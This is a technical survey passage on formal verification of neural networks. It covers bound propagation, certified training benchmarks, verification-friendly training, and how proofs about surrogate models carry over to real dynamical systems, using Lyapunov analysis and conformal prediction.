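The lower bound combines the first neuron's output at x = −1 with the second's at x = 1, although x cannot take both values at once. Linear relaxation reduces this error by keeping x in the formulas. Both neurons here are unstable, meaning that their inputs can be positive or negative within the region. If an unstable neuron's input z ranges from L to U, its output is at most U(z − L)/(U − L) and at least αz for any α between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output is then at most x + 1. With α = 1/3, the first neuron's output is at least x + 1/3. Subtracting gives f ≥ (x + 1/3) − (x + 1) − 1 = −5/3, and a similar calculation gives an upper bound of 5/3. The lower bound depends on α, and both α = 0 and α = 1 give −3, no better than intervals.

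A stable neuron needs no such approximation because it is linear over the whole region. The table shows the effect on smaller regions.

| Values of x | Unstable neurons | True range of f | Intervals | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 to 2.2 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 | −1 to 1 | −3 to 3 | −1.67 to 1.67 |

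Linear relaxation is always exact when every neuron is stable, whereas intervals can still be loose, as in the second row.

A complete verifier closes the remaining gap by splitting an unstable neuron into two cases, a procedure called branch and bound. If the first neuron is off, x is at most −1/3, the second neuron is off too, and f = −1. If the first neuron is on, x is at least −1/3 and the second neuron's output is at most (3x + 1)/2, so f ≥ (3x + 1)/2 − 1 ≥ −1. One split is enough here, but each unstable neuron can double the number of cases.

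The same function has another form, in which one neuron feeds the other:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(3x + 1)).

The inner neuron's output lies between 0 and 4, the outer neuron's between 0 and 2, and f between −1 and 1. The intervals are now exact because x enters only once, even though both neurons are still unstable. This rewriting does not reduce accuracy. Nobody knows how to rewrite a large trained network this way, so engineers try to train networks that are easy to bound.

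### Putting the bound into the loss

Certified training computes the loss from the verifier's bound on the network's output instead of the output itself. Suppose f is the correct class's lead over its rival, the input is x = 0.4, and an attacker can move x by up to 0.2. The lead is 1 at x = 0.4 and falls to 0.6 at the worst point, x = 0.2. Interval bound propagation (IBP) guarantees only that the lead is at least −0.2. The table shows six ways of applying the loss log(1 + exp(−lead)).

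| Training method | Lead used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| SABR, half-size box | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| CC-IBP, equal weights | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| MTL-IBP, equal weights | 0.6 and −0.2 | 0.62 |
| IBP | −0.2 | 0.80 |

Adversarial training uses the worst input that an attack finds, so it can underestimate the true worst-case loss, whereas IBP never does. SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP are compromises between the two. SABR propagates intervals through a smaller box around the attack's result, here from 0.2 to 0.4. CC-IBP averages the leads from the attack and from IBP, and MTL-IBP averages the losses. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains that such methods give better combinations of accuracy and certified robustness than pure IBP, which greatly reduces accuracy on unmodified inputs. Their loss is no longer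 a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the trained network needs a separate check, usually by branch and bound.

To reduce an IBP loss, training has to narrow the intervals. A layer multiplies the width of each incoming interval by the absolute value of a weight, so smaller weights help. A neuron that is off throughout the region adds no width. In the first form of the clipped line, changing the second neuron's bias from −1 to −1.8 switches it off for all x between 0.2 and 0.6. The guaranteed lead rises from −0.2 to 0.6, which is the true minimum over that range. However, f(0.6) changes from 1 to 1.8. This would not affect a classifier's decision, but it would make a surrogate wrong by 0.8.

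### Why a tighter bound can train a worse network

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that networks trained with tighter relaxations often had lower certified robustness than networks trained with intervals, even though intervals give looser bounds. De Palma attributes the advantage of loose relaxations to their relative smoothness and continuity.

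The problem occurs even with a single neuron. A common rule for linear relaxation sets α to 1 if U is larger than |L| and to 0 otherwise. If the neuron's input runs from −1 to 0.99, the lower bound on its output is 0. If it runs from −1 to 1.01, the lower bound is −1. A tiny change in a weight can move the bound by about 1, and the gradient does not capture this jump. The interval lower bound is 0 in both cases.

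The paradox is weaker than it first seemed, though. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, re-tuned four methods using 300 training runs per method and benchmark. One of them, CROWN-IBP, applies linear relaxation to the final output and intervals to the layers before it, and can shift towards pure intervals during training. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 2/255, it certified 60.9% of test images, five percentage points more than IBP. The best setting at this radius kept much of the tighter bound, while the best setting at 8/255 ended with almost pure intervals. More neurons are unstable in larger regions, which may be why the tighter bound becomes harder to train with.

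### Accuracy in the infinity norm

These methods usually limit the change to each pixel value separately (the infinity norm), not the total Euclidean change. Mao and colleagues systematically tuned the main methods for CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that provides a baseline. The table compares its results with those of De Palma and of Kaulen and colleagues. Each cell gives accuracy on unmodified images, then certified accuracy, in per cent. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

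| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CTBench | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| IBP, re-tuned | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP, CTBench | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
| CROWN-IBP, re-tuned | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR, CTBench | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| SABR, re-tuned | 80.2 / 64.4 | 56.1 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
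| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| MTL-IBP, re-tuned | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| CC-IBP with a teacher | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |

Re-tuning alone raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy by almost nine points at radius 2/255 and SABR's by more than eleven on TinyImageNet, so poor settings caused much of the accuracy loss in earlier networks. At radius 8/255, every method certifies about 35% of test inputs, and properly tuned IBP does as well as its successors. De Palma notes that Lipschitz-based networks do better at this radius and suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited there.

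The re-tuned figures somewhat overstate performance because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is usual in the field. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate validation images, the results were almost always worse.

The last row comes from De Palma, who trains a "teacher" network adversarially, then trains a second network to imitate the teacher's internal features while also minimising the CC-IBP loss. At 2/255, the teacher has 88.2% clean accuracy and 73.3% accuracy under attack, but branch and bound certifies only 1.2% of the images tried, with up to ten minutes for each. The second network has 81.6% clean accuracy, 70.7% accuracy under attack and 64.4% certified accuracy. Because its accuracy under attack is slightly lower than the teacher's, most of the gain in certified accuracy probably comes from easier proofs rather than greater robustness.

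At 8/255, clean accuracy falls much further, from 78.2% to 55.1%, while certified accuracy rises from zero to 35.8%. The second network's accuracy under attack is 36.8%, so a better verifier could raise its certified accuracy by at most about one point.

### What networks with tight bounds can represent

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved that the form of a ReLU network does not prevent it from having both high accuracy and tight interval bounds. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network matches the function to within that tolerance, and its interval bounds on every box of inputs match the function's true range on that box to within the same tolerance.

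Interval bounds cannot always be exact, however, even for a function as simple as |x|. Suppose a feedforward ReLU network computes |x|, and its interval upper bound is exact on every small interval from −t to t. The output reaches this bound at both ends. Each neuron feeding the output must then be at the same extreme of its own interval at both ends, so it has the same value at t and −t. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, back to the first. In the first layer, each neuron's input has the form wx + b, which takes the same value at t and −t only if w = 0. The network would therefore be constant near zero, so it could not compute |x|.

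A larger network can get as close as we like. The usual form, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has an interval upper bound of 2 for x between −1 and 1, twice the true maximum. Instead, we can build |x| from ten slices, each 0.1 high. For k from 0 to 9, slice k is

min(0.1, clip(x − 0.1k, 0, 0.1) + clip(−x − 0.1k, 0, 0.1)).

The slices add up to exactly |x| on this range. Each has an interval of 0 to 0.1, so the total upper bound is 1, which is correct. For x between −0.05 and 0.05, the bound is 0.1 instead of 0.05, and this excess of 0.05 is the largest possible. With the nested form for each clip, the network needs 50 neurons instead of 2. A hundred slices would reduce the largest excess to 0.005 and take 500 neurons, but no finite number of slices removes it. The approximation theorem is therefore compatible with the impossibility of exact bounds.

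Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) also proved that for any network that classifies just three points, some valid specification about those points cannot be proved with intervals. This specification is chosen after the network is fixed, whereas the approximation theorem fixes the function and the tolerance and then looks for a network. They also describe sets of well-separated points that no network with one hidden layer can classify in a way that intervals can prove robust; the approximation theorem allows more layers.

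Linear relaxation can also give loose bounds. The larger of two inputs equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its maximum on the unit square is 1, but relaxing the neuron gives an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) proved that even the tightest relaxation that treats neurons one at a time cannot give exact bounds for simple functions of this kind, no matter which ReLU network represents them. A classifier can be verified without exact bounds if its margin is large enough, so none of these theorems explains why CIFAR-10 results have stalled at 35%.

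### Helping the solver after and during training

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, start from a trained network and set as many weights as possible to zero, one layer at a time. They use linear programming to minimise the total size of the weights, on the condition that every image in a validation set still activates the same neurons and gets the same predicted class. This leaves plenty of freedom, because a first-layer neuron for handwritten digits has 784 weights and the validation set has only 200 images.

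Training a network with two layers of 50 neurons to be easy to verify raised the share of test images proved robust at radius 0.03 from 22.5% to 75.5%. With eight layers of 200 neurons, the share rose from 22.5% to 80% at radius 0.01, but was still only 3% at radius 0.03. A slower verifier proved more images robust in both versions of the larger network, and at radius 0.01 its average time fell from 240 to 94 seconds. Accuracy on digits stayed about the same. On medical recordings, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% for detecting epileptic seizures and rose from 91.5% to 92.0% for detecting irregular heartbeats.

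Baninajjar and colleagues also ran an exact solver on the smallest network, checking each of 200 images against nine wrong classes. The solver timed out on 954 cases with the original network and 288 with the sparse one. In 269 cases, it proved that the original network was not robust and that the sparse one was. Making the network sparse had therefore changed the function it computes, as well as making it easier to verify.

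In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead add a penalty during training. For each image, they search for the nearby input that most changes the pattern of neuron activity, then penalise the difference. This encourages neurons to stay on or off throughout the neighbourhood, and it doesn't require computing any bounds. The table gives results for their largest digit network, with 1.9 million parameters and a limit of two minutes per image. TRADES and Madry are adversarial training methods, and ReLU stability penalises neurons whose interval contains zero.

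| Training | Test accuracy | Verified at 0.1 | Verified at 0.2 | Stable neurons at 0.2 | Mean time at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 99.1% | 94.5% | 2.3% | 17.2% | 112 s |
| Madry | 99.3% | 87.8% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 113 s |
| ReLU stability | 99.3% | 86.0% | 1.5% | 4.3% | 113 s |
| Consistency | 99.0% | 96.6% | 46.3% | 68.7% | 68 s |
| ReLU stability and consistency | 98.8% | 96.6% | 88.5% | 78.9% | 16 s |

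All of these networks keep about 96% accuracy under attack at radius 0.2, so the large differences in the share verified reflect how easy the proofs are. Combining the two penalties lowers accuracy by half a point here. In smaller networks the combination lowered accuracy by about three points, and adding the consistency penalty to Madry training lowered it by four to six points and reduced the share verified at radius 0.1.

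Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with interval-based training (IBP), which looks stronger when the radius is known in advance. At radius 0.3, their best network is 79.4% verified with 95.4% accuracy, while the IBP network that Kaulen and colleagues re-tuned is 94.0% verified with 98.5% accuracy. The architectures and time limits differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

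### Surrogates inside an optimisation problem

An engineer may want to find the input that minimises a surrogate's output, such as the cheapest design, and prove that no other input does better. Mixed-integer programming can do both, using one on/off variable for each unstable ReLU. The bounds must then hold over the whole range of inputs, not just near one point. Some neurons have to be unstable over that range, because otherwise the surrogate would be linear.

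Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, tested several penalties meant to make this problem easier. One is the sum of the widths of the neurons' input intervals. Another is the gap between the network's output at a training point and the bound from a linear program in which the on/off variables may take fractional values. The table covers networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, fitted to three standard test functions with many peaks or valleys. Errors are relative to the unpenalised network and averaged over the three functions. The last three columns give solving times in seconds, with a limit of 1,800.

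| Penalty and weight | Relative test error | Himmelblau | Peaks | Ackley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |
| Size of weights, 10⁻⁴ | 32.9 | 2.0 | 91 | 1,304 |
| Gap, 10⁻⁴ | 0.90 | 582 | 70 | 592 |
| Width, 10⁻⁴ | 0.78 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 470 |
| Width, 10⁻³ | 1.75 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Width and gap, 10⁻⁴ | 0.89 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Width and gap, 10⁻² | 42.9 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

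The weak combined penalty made the problems hundreds or thousands of times faster to solve and slightly reduced the average error. Tsay suggests that mild penalties may improve generalisation but does not claim this as a general result. The strong combined penalty made the problems almost instant to solve because it left the surrogate too simple, with 43 times the error.

The gap penalty closes the gap almost completely but leaves practically all 125 neurons unstable, so the solver still has many cases to consider. The width penalty stabilises neurons. With the weak combination of the two penalties, 77 remain unstable for Himmelblau and 100 for Ackley. On a five-dimensional version of Ackley, with 250 neurons, the combination cut the solving time from over 1,800 seconds to about half a second. Training takes up to ten times as long, about 18 minutes instead of two for the five-layer networks,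 but is done only once.

### The Airbus stress surrogate

The local stability requirement for the Airbus surrogate has two parts. Let x be the recorded loads and x′ any loads that each differ from the recorded value by at most 5%. For every stress fᵢ,

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1 if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10, and
|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05·|fᵢ(x)| otherwise.

The loads and stresses are normalised, so they have no physical units. The requirement is relative for stresses above 10, and the tolerance drops from 1 to 0.5 at that point and returns to 1 only at 20. Ducoffe and colleagues found that almost all violations occurred at stresses above 10.

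The share of test points proved stable was 55.8% after 2 epochs of training and 55.2% after 500. Longer training made verification harder. Bound propagation left 23 stable points undecided instead of 4, the complete solver needed about 13 seconds per undecided point instead of one second, and the whole procedure took 320 seconds instead of 16.6.

The remaining points are real violations, so a network with fewer unstable neurons could shorten the 320 seconds but could not raise the share proved stable unless its function also changed. In contrast, the adversarially trained image classifier had low certified accuracy mainly because the proofs were too hard.

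Changing the function may not be desirable either, because the simulation itself might break the requirement where large loads nearly cancel. If one load contributes 60 to a stress and another contributes −40, the stress is 20 and the tolerance is 1, or 5%. Moving both loads by 5% in the worst directions changes the stress by 3 + 2 = 5. A sum like this meets the relative requirement only if all its terms have the same sign. Where the simulation breaks the requirement, training the surrogate for stability would make it less faithful to the simulation. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest examining whether a looser requirement would be feasible.

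Airbus has since tried training for stability. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes two methods. One adds perturbed loads to the training data, with target stresses kept inside the permitted range. The other computes bounds on each stress during training and penalises any part of them outside that range. For five of the most troublesome stresses, each with its own network, the second method reduced the success rate of attacks by 5–10% compared with earlier models. This is encouraging, but a failed attack does not prove that a point is stable, so the share of points proved stable would be a better measure of progress.

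## Carrying a proof from the surrogate to the real system

A proof about a surrogate carries over to the simulation it replaces only where the proof's margin exceeds a bound e on the surrogate's error. The proofs about the Airbus network therefore do not apply to the simulation that network replaces. The margin requirement is a particular problem for dynamic systems, because a stability proof has no margin at the resting point.

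### Regions of attraction

The region of attraction of a resting point is the set of starting states from which the system settles there. Engineers rarely know it exactly, so they use a Lyapunov function V to prove that some smaller set lies inside it. Checking that V falls everywhere in a box of states does not prove that the whole box lies inside the region, because a trajectory can leave the box while V is still falling, and the check does not cover states outside the box.

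The two-state model used earlier, x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂, shows how a trajectory can leave the region where a Lyapunov function was checked. Its Lyapunov function is V = x₁² + 16x₂². Suppose an engineer has checked V only on the square where both states lie between −1 and 1. The state (0, 1) moves to (2, 0.5), outside the square, although V falls from 16 to 8. The proof still holds on the ellipse where V is below 1, which lies inside the square. V falls at every step from there, so trajectories that start in the ellipse stay in it and settle. The ellipse covers only about 20% of the square, even though this model settles from every state.

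*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to automate this check with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines bound propagation with branch and bound. The verifier accepts only boxes as input, so the engineer chooses a box and a level c. The verifier must then prove that, for every state in the box with V below c, V decreases and the next state stays in the box. In discrete time, a single step can jump over the boundary, so *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) chooses c using a larger box that contains every possible next state.

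### How model error shrinks the region

Let the surrogate be x′ = g(x) and the real system x′ = f(x), with |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ e at every state in the region. Along a real trajectory, V changes at the rate

∇V·f = ∇V·g + ∇V·(f − g) ≤ ∇V·g + |∇V|·e.

The proof therefore carries over wherever −∇V·g > |∇V|·e, that is, where V falls faster in the surrogate than the error could raise it. The surrogate's g is zero at the resting point, so the condition fails at and near that point for any positive e. It can also fail near the edge of the region of attraction, where a small difference can change whether a trajectory settles or escapes.

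For example, g(x) = −x + x³ settles at zero from every start between −1 and 1. With V = x²/2, the condition becomes |x|(1 − x²) > e. The left side is zero at x = 0, peaks at 0.385 when |x| is 0.577, and returns to zero at |x| = 1.

| Error bound e | Largest starting distance from zero | Proved final distance from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.946 | 0.101 |
| 0.3 | 0.786 | 0.339 |
| 0.385 or more | none | none |

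This loss is unavoidable for any proof that uses only the error bound. With e = 0.1, the real system could be x′ = −x + x³ + 0.1, which has a stable equilibrium at 0.101 instead of zero and grows without limit from any start above 0.946.

The share of starting points that the guarantee covers depends on how close to zero the user needs the system to settle. If all starting points between −1 and 1 are equally likely, a guarantee that the system ends within 0.35 of zero covers 94.6% of them at e = 0.1 and 78.6% at e = 0.3. A guarantee that it ends within 0.2 of zero also covers 94.6% at e = 0.1, but 0% at e = 0.3.

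The hole around the resting point disappears if the error bound shrinks towards that point. With |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ 0.3|x|, the condition in the example becomes 1 − x² > 0.3, which holds at every nonzero state within 0.837 of zero. *Stability Transfer for Autonomous Systems via Higher-Order Taylor-Truncated Lyapunov Certificates* (2026) uses such a bound for surrogates that are Taylor polynomials of the real dynamics. For example, replacing x′ = −sin x with x′ = −x causes an error of at most |x|³/6. V = x²/2 then provably falls in the real system wherever |x|³/6 < |x|, which holds at every nonzero state within √6 ≈ 2.45 of zero. The true region of attraction extends to π, so the transferred proof covers 78% of it.

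A surrogate fitted to data usually has some error at the resting point, which leaves a hole around that point where the proof does not hold. *Sequentially learning regions of attraction from data* (2025) shrinks this hole in stages, for a system whose equations are unknown. One certificate proves that trajectories from a large region reach a smaller one, a new certificate covers the smaller region, and so on. The process ends when no hole is left, or when the remaining hole lies inside a set the engineer already knows to be attracted to the resting point.

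Safety proofs lose margin in a similar way. Suppose φ is positive in safe states and a controller ensures that φ never falls faster than αφ in the surrogate. Mootz and colleagues show that with a model error of γ, the real φ can drop as low as −Lγ/α, where L is the steepest slope of φ. With L = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 2, that limit is −0.05. An engineer can compensate by designing the controller for φ − 0.05 instead of φ, which excludes a strip of safe states along the boundary. This works only if the surrogate keeps every variable that matters for safety.

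### Checking neural Lyapunov functions

A neural network can represent more complicated Lyapunov functions than a quadratic can, so it may fit the true region of attraction more closely, but it also has to be checked. Even with a perfect model, the rate at which the Lyapunov function V decreases falls to zero at the resting point, so slightly loose bounds are enough to make the verifier fail there. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) leaves a small set around the resting point out of the check. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) covers that set with a separate mathematical bound and uses the solver only on states outside it.

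The clearest recent progress is in speed. Earlier researchers mostly used dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses the network's Lipschitz structure instead. For an inverted pendulum, proving that V falls took 0.6 to 0.8 seconds on an ordinary processor and succeeded in every trial, while dReal ran out of time after an hour in two of four trials. These times are a poor guide to larger systems because a pendulum has only two state variables. *Hyperlyve* (2026) checks the linear pieces of a ReLU network in parallel.

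A fast check can still certify only a small region. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* includes a model of two connected power generators, whose state is their relative angle and speed. The study trained 20 networks to certify contraction on each of three square regions. On the smallest, which extends 0.25 in each direction, all 20 passed, with a median checking time of 0.07 seconds. On a square twice as wide, none passed until the verifier could use eight times as many boxes, and then only two did. None passed on the largest.

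A classical energy argument covers a larger region. The model's energy falls whenever the generators are moving relative to each other, which proves that they settle from any initial angle between about −0.54 and 1.05 radians if they start at zero relative speed. The certified contraction region covers only −0.21 to 0.24 radians, but contraction also guarantees a rate of convergence, which the energy argument does not. However, a fixed 2 × 2 matrix chosen by hand also certifies contraction on the smallest square, so the neural network was not needed for this result.

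### Error bounds from known equations

When a surrogate replaces a slow computation, the engineer usually knows the equations and can compute e from them. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) does this by dividing the inputs into boxes and replacing the real dynamics in each box with a linear function plus a bound on its error. A network verifier then either proves that the surrogate is within a tolerance ε of the real dynamics or returns a possible counterexample. If the linear approximation is too rough or the counterexample is false, the method halves the box and tries again.

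One of their examples is a water tank whose level x follows x′ = 1.5 − √x, for levels between 0.1 and 10. In a box of half-width 0.1 around x = 1, the linear approximation is wrong by at most 0.0015. In a box of the same size around x = 0.2, where the square root curves more sharply, the error can reach 0.019. The tolerance is 0.007, so the algorithm keeps the first box and splits the second.

The result is a model of the form x′ = N(x) + d, where N is the network and d is any disturbance of size at most ε. Anything the engineer proves for all such disturbances is also true of the real system. The method doesn't require the network to have a special structure, so it adds computing time but doesn't reduce accuracy. Mathiesen and colleagues verified nine networks with three layers of 64 neurons, each in under 200 seconds, while dReal took more than an hour on seven of them. dReal was sometimes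 faster on the smallest networks.

Checking box by box also shows where a surrogate fails. A Koopman model that predicts 50 steps ahead had a mean squared error of only 0.002 on validation data, but Mathiesen and colleagues found 1,955 counterexamples where its error exceeded 0.1. They certified the model on the other 97.2% of the domain in 64 minutes, so an engineer can still use it there.

They also compressed a network with 4.2 million parameters to one with 67,000 and bounded the difference between them. This took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes for a tolerance of 0.6. The larger network had learned from trajectories of the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system with three variables, so the bound limits how far the smaller network differs from the larger one, not from the Lorenz system. Highly coupled systems with more inputs can need exponentially more boxes.

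The contraction study shows that the fitting error can be a misleading substitute for e. It fitted a surrogate to 300 noise-free samples from a system with known polynomial equations, with a root-mean-square training error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. However, the rates of change in the training data were finite-difference estimates with a time step of 0.01, and the surrogate reproduced their slight errors. Comparing the surrogate with the true equations gave error bounds of 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ for the values and 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the slopes, more than a hundred billion times the fitting error. These errors used up 95% of the certificate's initial margin of 0.005. The proof still held, but this could be checked only because the true equations were known.

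For some equations, an engineer can bound the error of a single prediction without solving them. For example, a 1-ohm and a 3-ohm resistor in parallel, with another 1-ohm resistor in series, have a total resistance of 1.75 ohms. Suppose we apply 1 volt and guess that half of it falls across the parallel pair. These voltages would dissipate 0.583 watts. The true voltages dissipate the least power possible, so the resistance is at least 1/0.583, or 1.714 ohms. If we instead send in 1 amp and guess that it splits 0.7 to 0.3 between the parallel resistors, the circuit would dissipate 1.76 watts, and by a similar argument the resistance is at most 1.76 ohms. The two bounds are correct and close together even though both guesses are wrong.

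*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) applies this principle to surrogates that predict the electric field around an electrode used to treat heart tissue. A small independent program checks each prediction and computes bounds on the electrode's impedance. For one type of surrogate, the bounds were correct both inside and outside the training range, with widths of at most 0.0021% inside it and between 0.3% and 25% outside it. Another type, the Fourier neural operator, at first gave bounds too wide to be useful. After changes to its output grid and training, they were under 1% wide in all 12 tests inside the training range. The guarantee applies only to the stated equations, so the check would not detect a wrong value for the tissue's conductivity. The problem is also linear and does not change with time, which makes such bounds much easier to obtain.

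In a chaotic system, a tiny error soon makes the surrogate's trajectory useless as a prediction, so a bound on e proves little about long-term behaviour. Loh and Mireles James (2026), in *Data-Driven Discovery and Rigorous Certification of Periodic Solutions in Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*, instead fit a polynomial surrogate to simulated data, find a repeating cycle in it, and prove that the real equation has a cycle nearby. For the Mackey–Glass equation, a chaotic model from physiology, the real cycle lies within 6 × 10⁻⁴ of the surrogate's. This does not prove that the cycle is stable or that the surrogate is accurate elsewhere.

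### Error bounds from measurements

If the equations are unknown, the engineer can measure the error at many points and use a Lipschitz constant to bound it between them. Suppose the measured error is at most ε at every sample, every state lies within a distance τ of some sample, and the difference f − g has a Lipschitz constant of L. Then the error is at most e = ε + Lτ at every state.

L is difficult to bound from samples alone, because the real system could have a narrow spike between two of them, however many the engineer takes. The engineer therefore has to know a limit on how steep the real system can be, for example from physics, and the surrogate's own Lipschitz constant is not enough. Contraction proofs also require a bound on the error in the surrogate's slopes.

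The number of samples needed grows very quickly with the number of state variables. On a box that extends from −1 to 1 in each of n dimensions, a grid with N points per axis leaves some states √n/(N − 1) away from the nearest grid point. The table shows how many points it takes to keep the term Lτ below 0.1 when L = 1.

| State variables | Points per axis | Total samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
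| 2 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 19 | 6,859 |
| 4 | 21 | 194,481 |
| 6 | 26 | 309 million |
| 10 | 33 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |

The contraction study uses the same kind of grid to check its certificates. Its typical margin is small compared with the Lipschitz constant of the quantity it checks, so it needs about 250,000 points in two dimensions. If that ratio stayed the same, it would need 2.4 × 10¹¹ points in four dimensions. Dividing the region into boxes and splitting them only where necessary is much faster. One certificate took 121 boxes and 0.12 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds on the grid. In three dimensions this method certified 11 of 20 trained candidates, and the other nine reached the limit on the number of boxes. The method also needs a formula that it can bound over a whole box, which an engineer with only measurements does not have.

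### Conformal prediction and sampled tests

Statistical guarantees avoid this growth by being weaker. In conformal prediction, the engineer measures the surrogate's error on n random test cases. With n = 99, the error on the next random case has at least a 90% probability of being no larger than the 90th smallest measured error. This holds in any number of dimensions and for any surrogate, without a Lipschitz constant, but the probability is only an average over random cases.

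Conformal reachability extends this to trajectories. The engineer runs the real system from random starting states and records the largest gap between each real trajectory and the surrogate's prediction. Conformal prediction uses these gaps to compute a single bound that holds for a new trajectory with at least a chosen probability. The engineer then computes the set of states the surrogate can reach and enlarges it by the bound. If the enlarged set contains no unsafe states, a new real trajectory is safe with at least the chosen probability, provided its starting state comes from the same distribution.

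Dovelos calculated 90% conformal intervals for the electrode surrogates and tested them outside the training range. The intervals contained the true value in none of the 14 tests, while the bounds based on the equations were correct in all 14.

Krishnan and Deka (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Koopman Representations for Parameterized Closed-Loop Systems*, use sampling to decide where to trust a surrogate. Their Koopman model predicts how a system will behave under different controller settings, so the trusted region is a set of settings, not states. They try random settings on the real system from a fixed group of starting states and keep those for which the prediction error stays below 15% for 12 steps. They then draw the smallest convex shape around these settings, sample again inside it, and repeat. They retrain the model on the smaller region and continue until at least 95% of 1,500 random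 settings pass.

If 95% of a fresh sample of 1,500 settings pass, we can be 95% confident that about 94% or more of the region would pass the same test. This is good evidence, but not a proof for any particular setting. Krishnan and Deka say that untested settings may fail, and that accurate predictions do not show that a controller stabilises the system. For a robot arm with two joints, the procedure did not converge until they relaxed the error limit to 20%.

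Searching the region with an optimiser weakens the evidence further. The optimiser looks for the setting with the best predicted performance, so it may select settings where the surrogate overestimates performance. A failure rate of 5% among random settings therefore does not limit the failure rate among chosen ones. In the experiments, the chosen controllers did stabilise every system from the starting state tested.

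### Auditing a surrogate that chooses designs

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study this selection effect in design problems, where a surrogate ranks many candidates and each real evaluation is expensive. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The surrogate then overestimates its top-ranked candidate by about 2.5σ on average, even though it has no overall bias.

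Ordinary accuracy tests can completely miss a surrogate's tendency to overestimate the candidates it selects. Ma and Zhao trained two surrogates in the same way, and these seriously overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When each was used to choose the best of 1,000 candidates, one never seriously overestimated its choice and the other always did.

One approach is to audit the surrogate's choices instead of random candidates. The auditor draws a pool of 100 candidates, lets the surrogate choose one, and evaluates only that one. After 120 rounds, the results give a minimum value that most future choices should reach. In 16 comparisons of 120 evaluations each, at most 15% of later choices fell below this minimum, within the permitted 20%. A conformal bound calibrated on random candidates had the same 20% limit, but in the worst case 99% of choices violated the bound.

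Stronger guarantees require far more evaluations. The table compares four results from the paper. An evaluation here means one real measurement, such as training and testing a model. The figures for the two audits exclude the data used to train the surrogate.

| Evaluations | What they buy |
|---|---|
| 340 | A recommended design, with no limit on how much better another might be |
| 120 | A minimum value that at least 80% of the surrogate's future choices should reach |
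| At least 5,990 | At least 90% of future choices are close to the best in their pool of 100 |
| 480,555 | One design proved, with 90% confidence, to be close to the best of all 1,152 |

In the first and last rows, the task is the same: choosing settings for a machine-learning model from a list of 1,152. The shorter search evaluates promising settings and recommends the one with the best results so far. The longer search continues until it has ruled out every setting that could be better than its choice by more than 5% of the full range of performance. It was right in all ten runs. Raising the tolerance to 10% reduced the average number of evaluations to 274,144.

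The ratio of about 1,400 to 1 is specific to this certified search. Each evaluation included random noise, and 8.4% of the settings were within 5% of the best, so separating them took many repeated measurements. With exact measurements, evaluating each of the 1,152 settings once would have identified the best.

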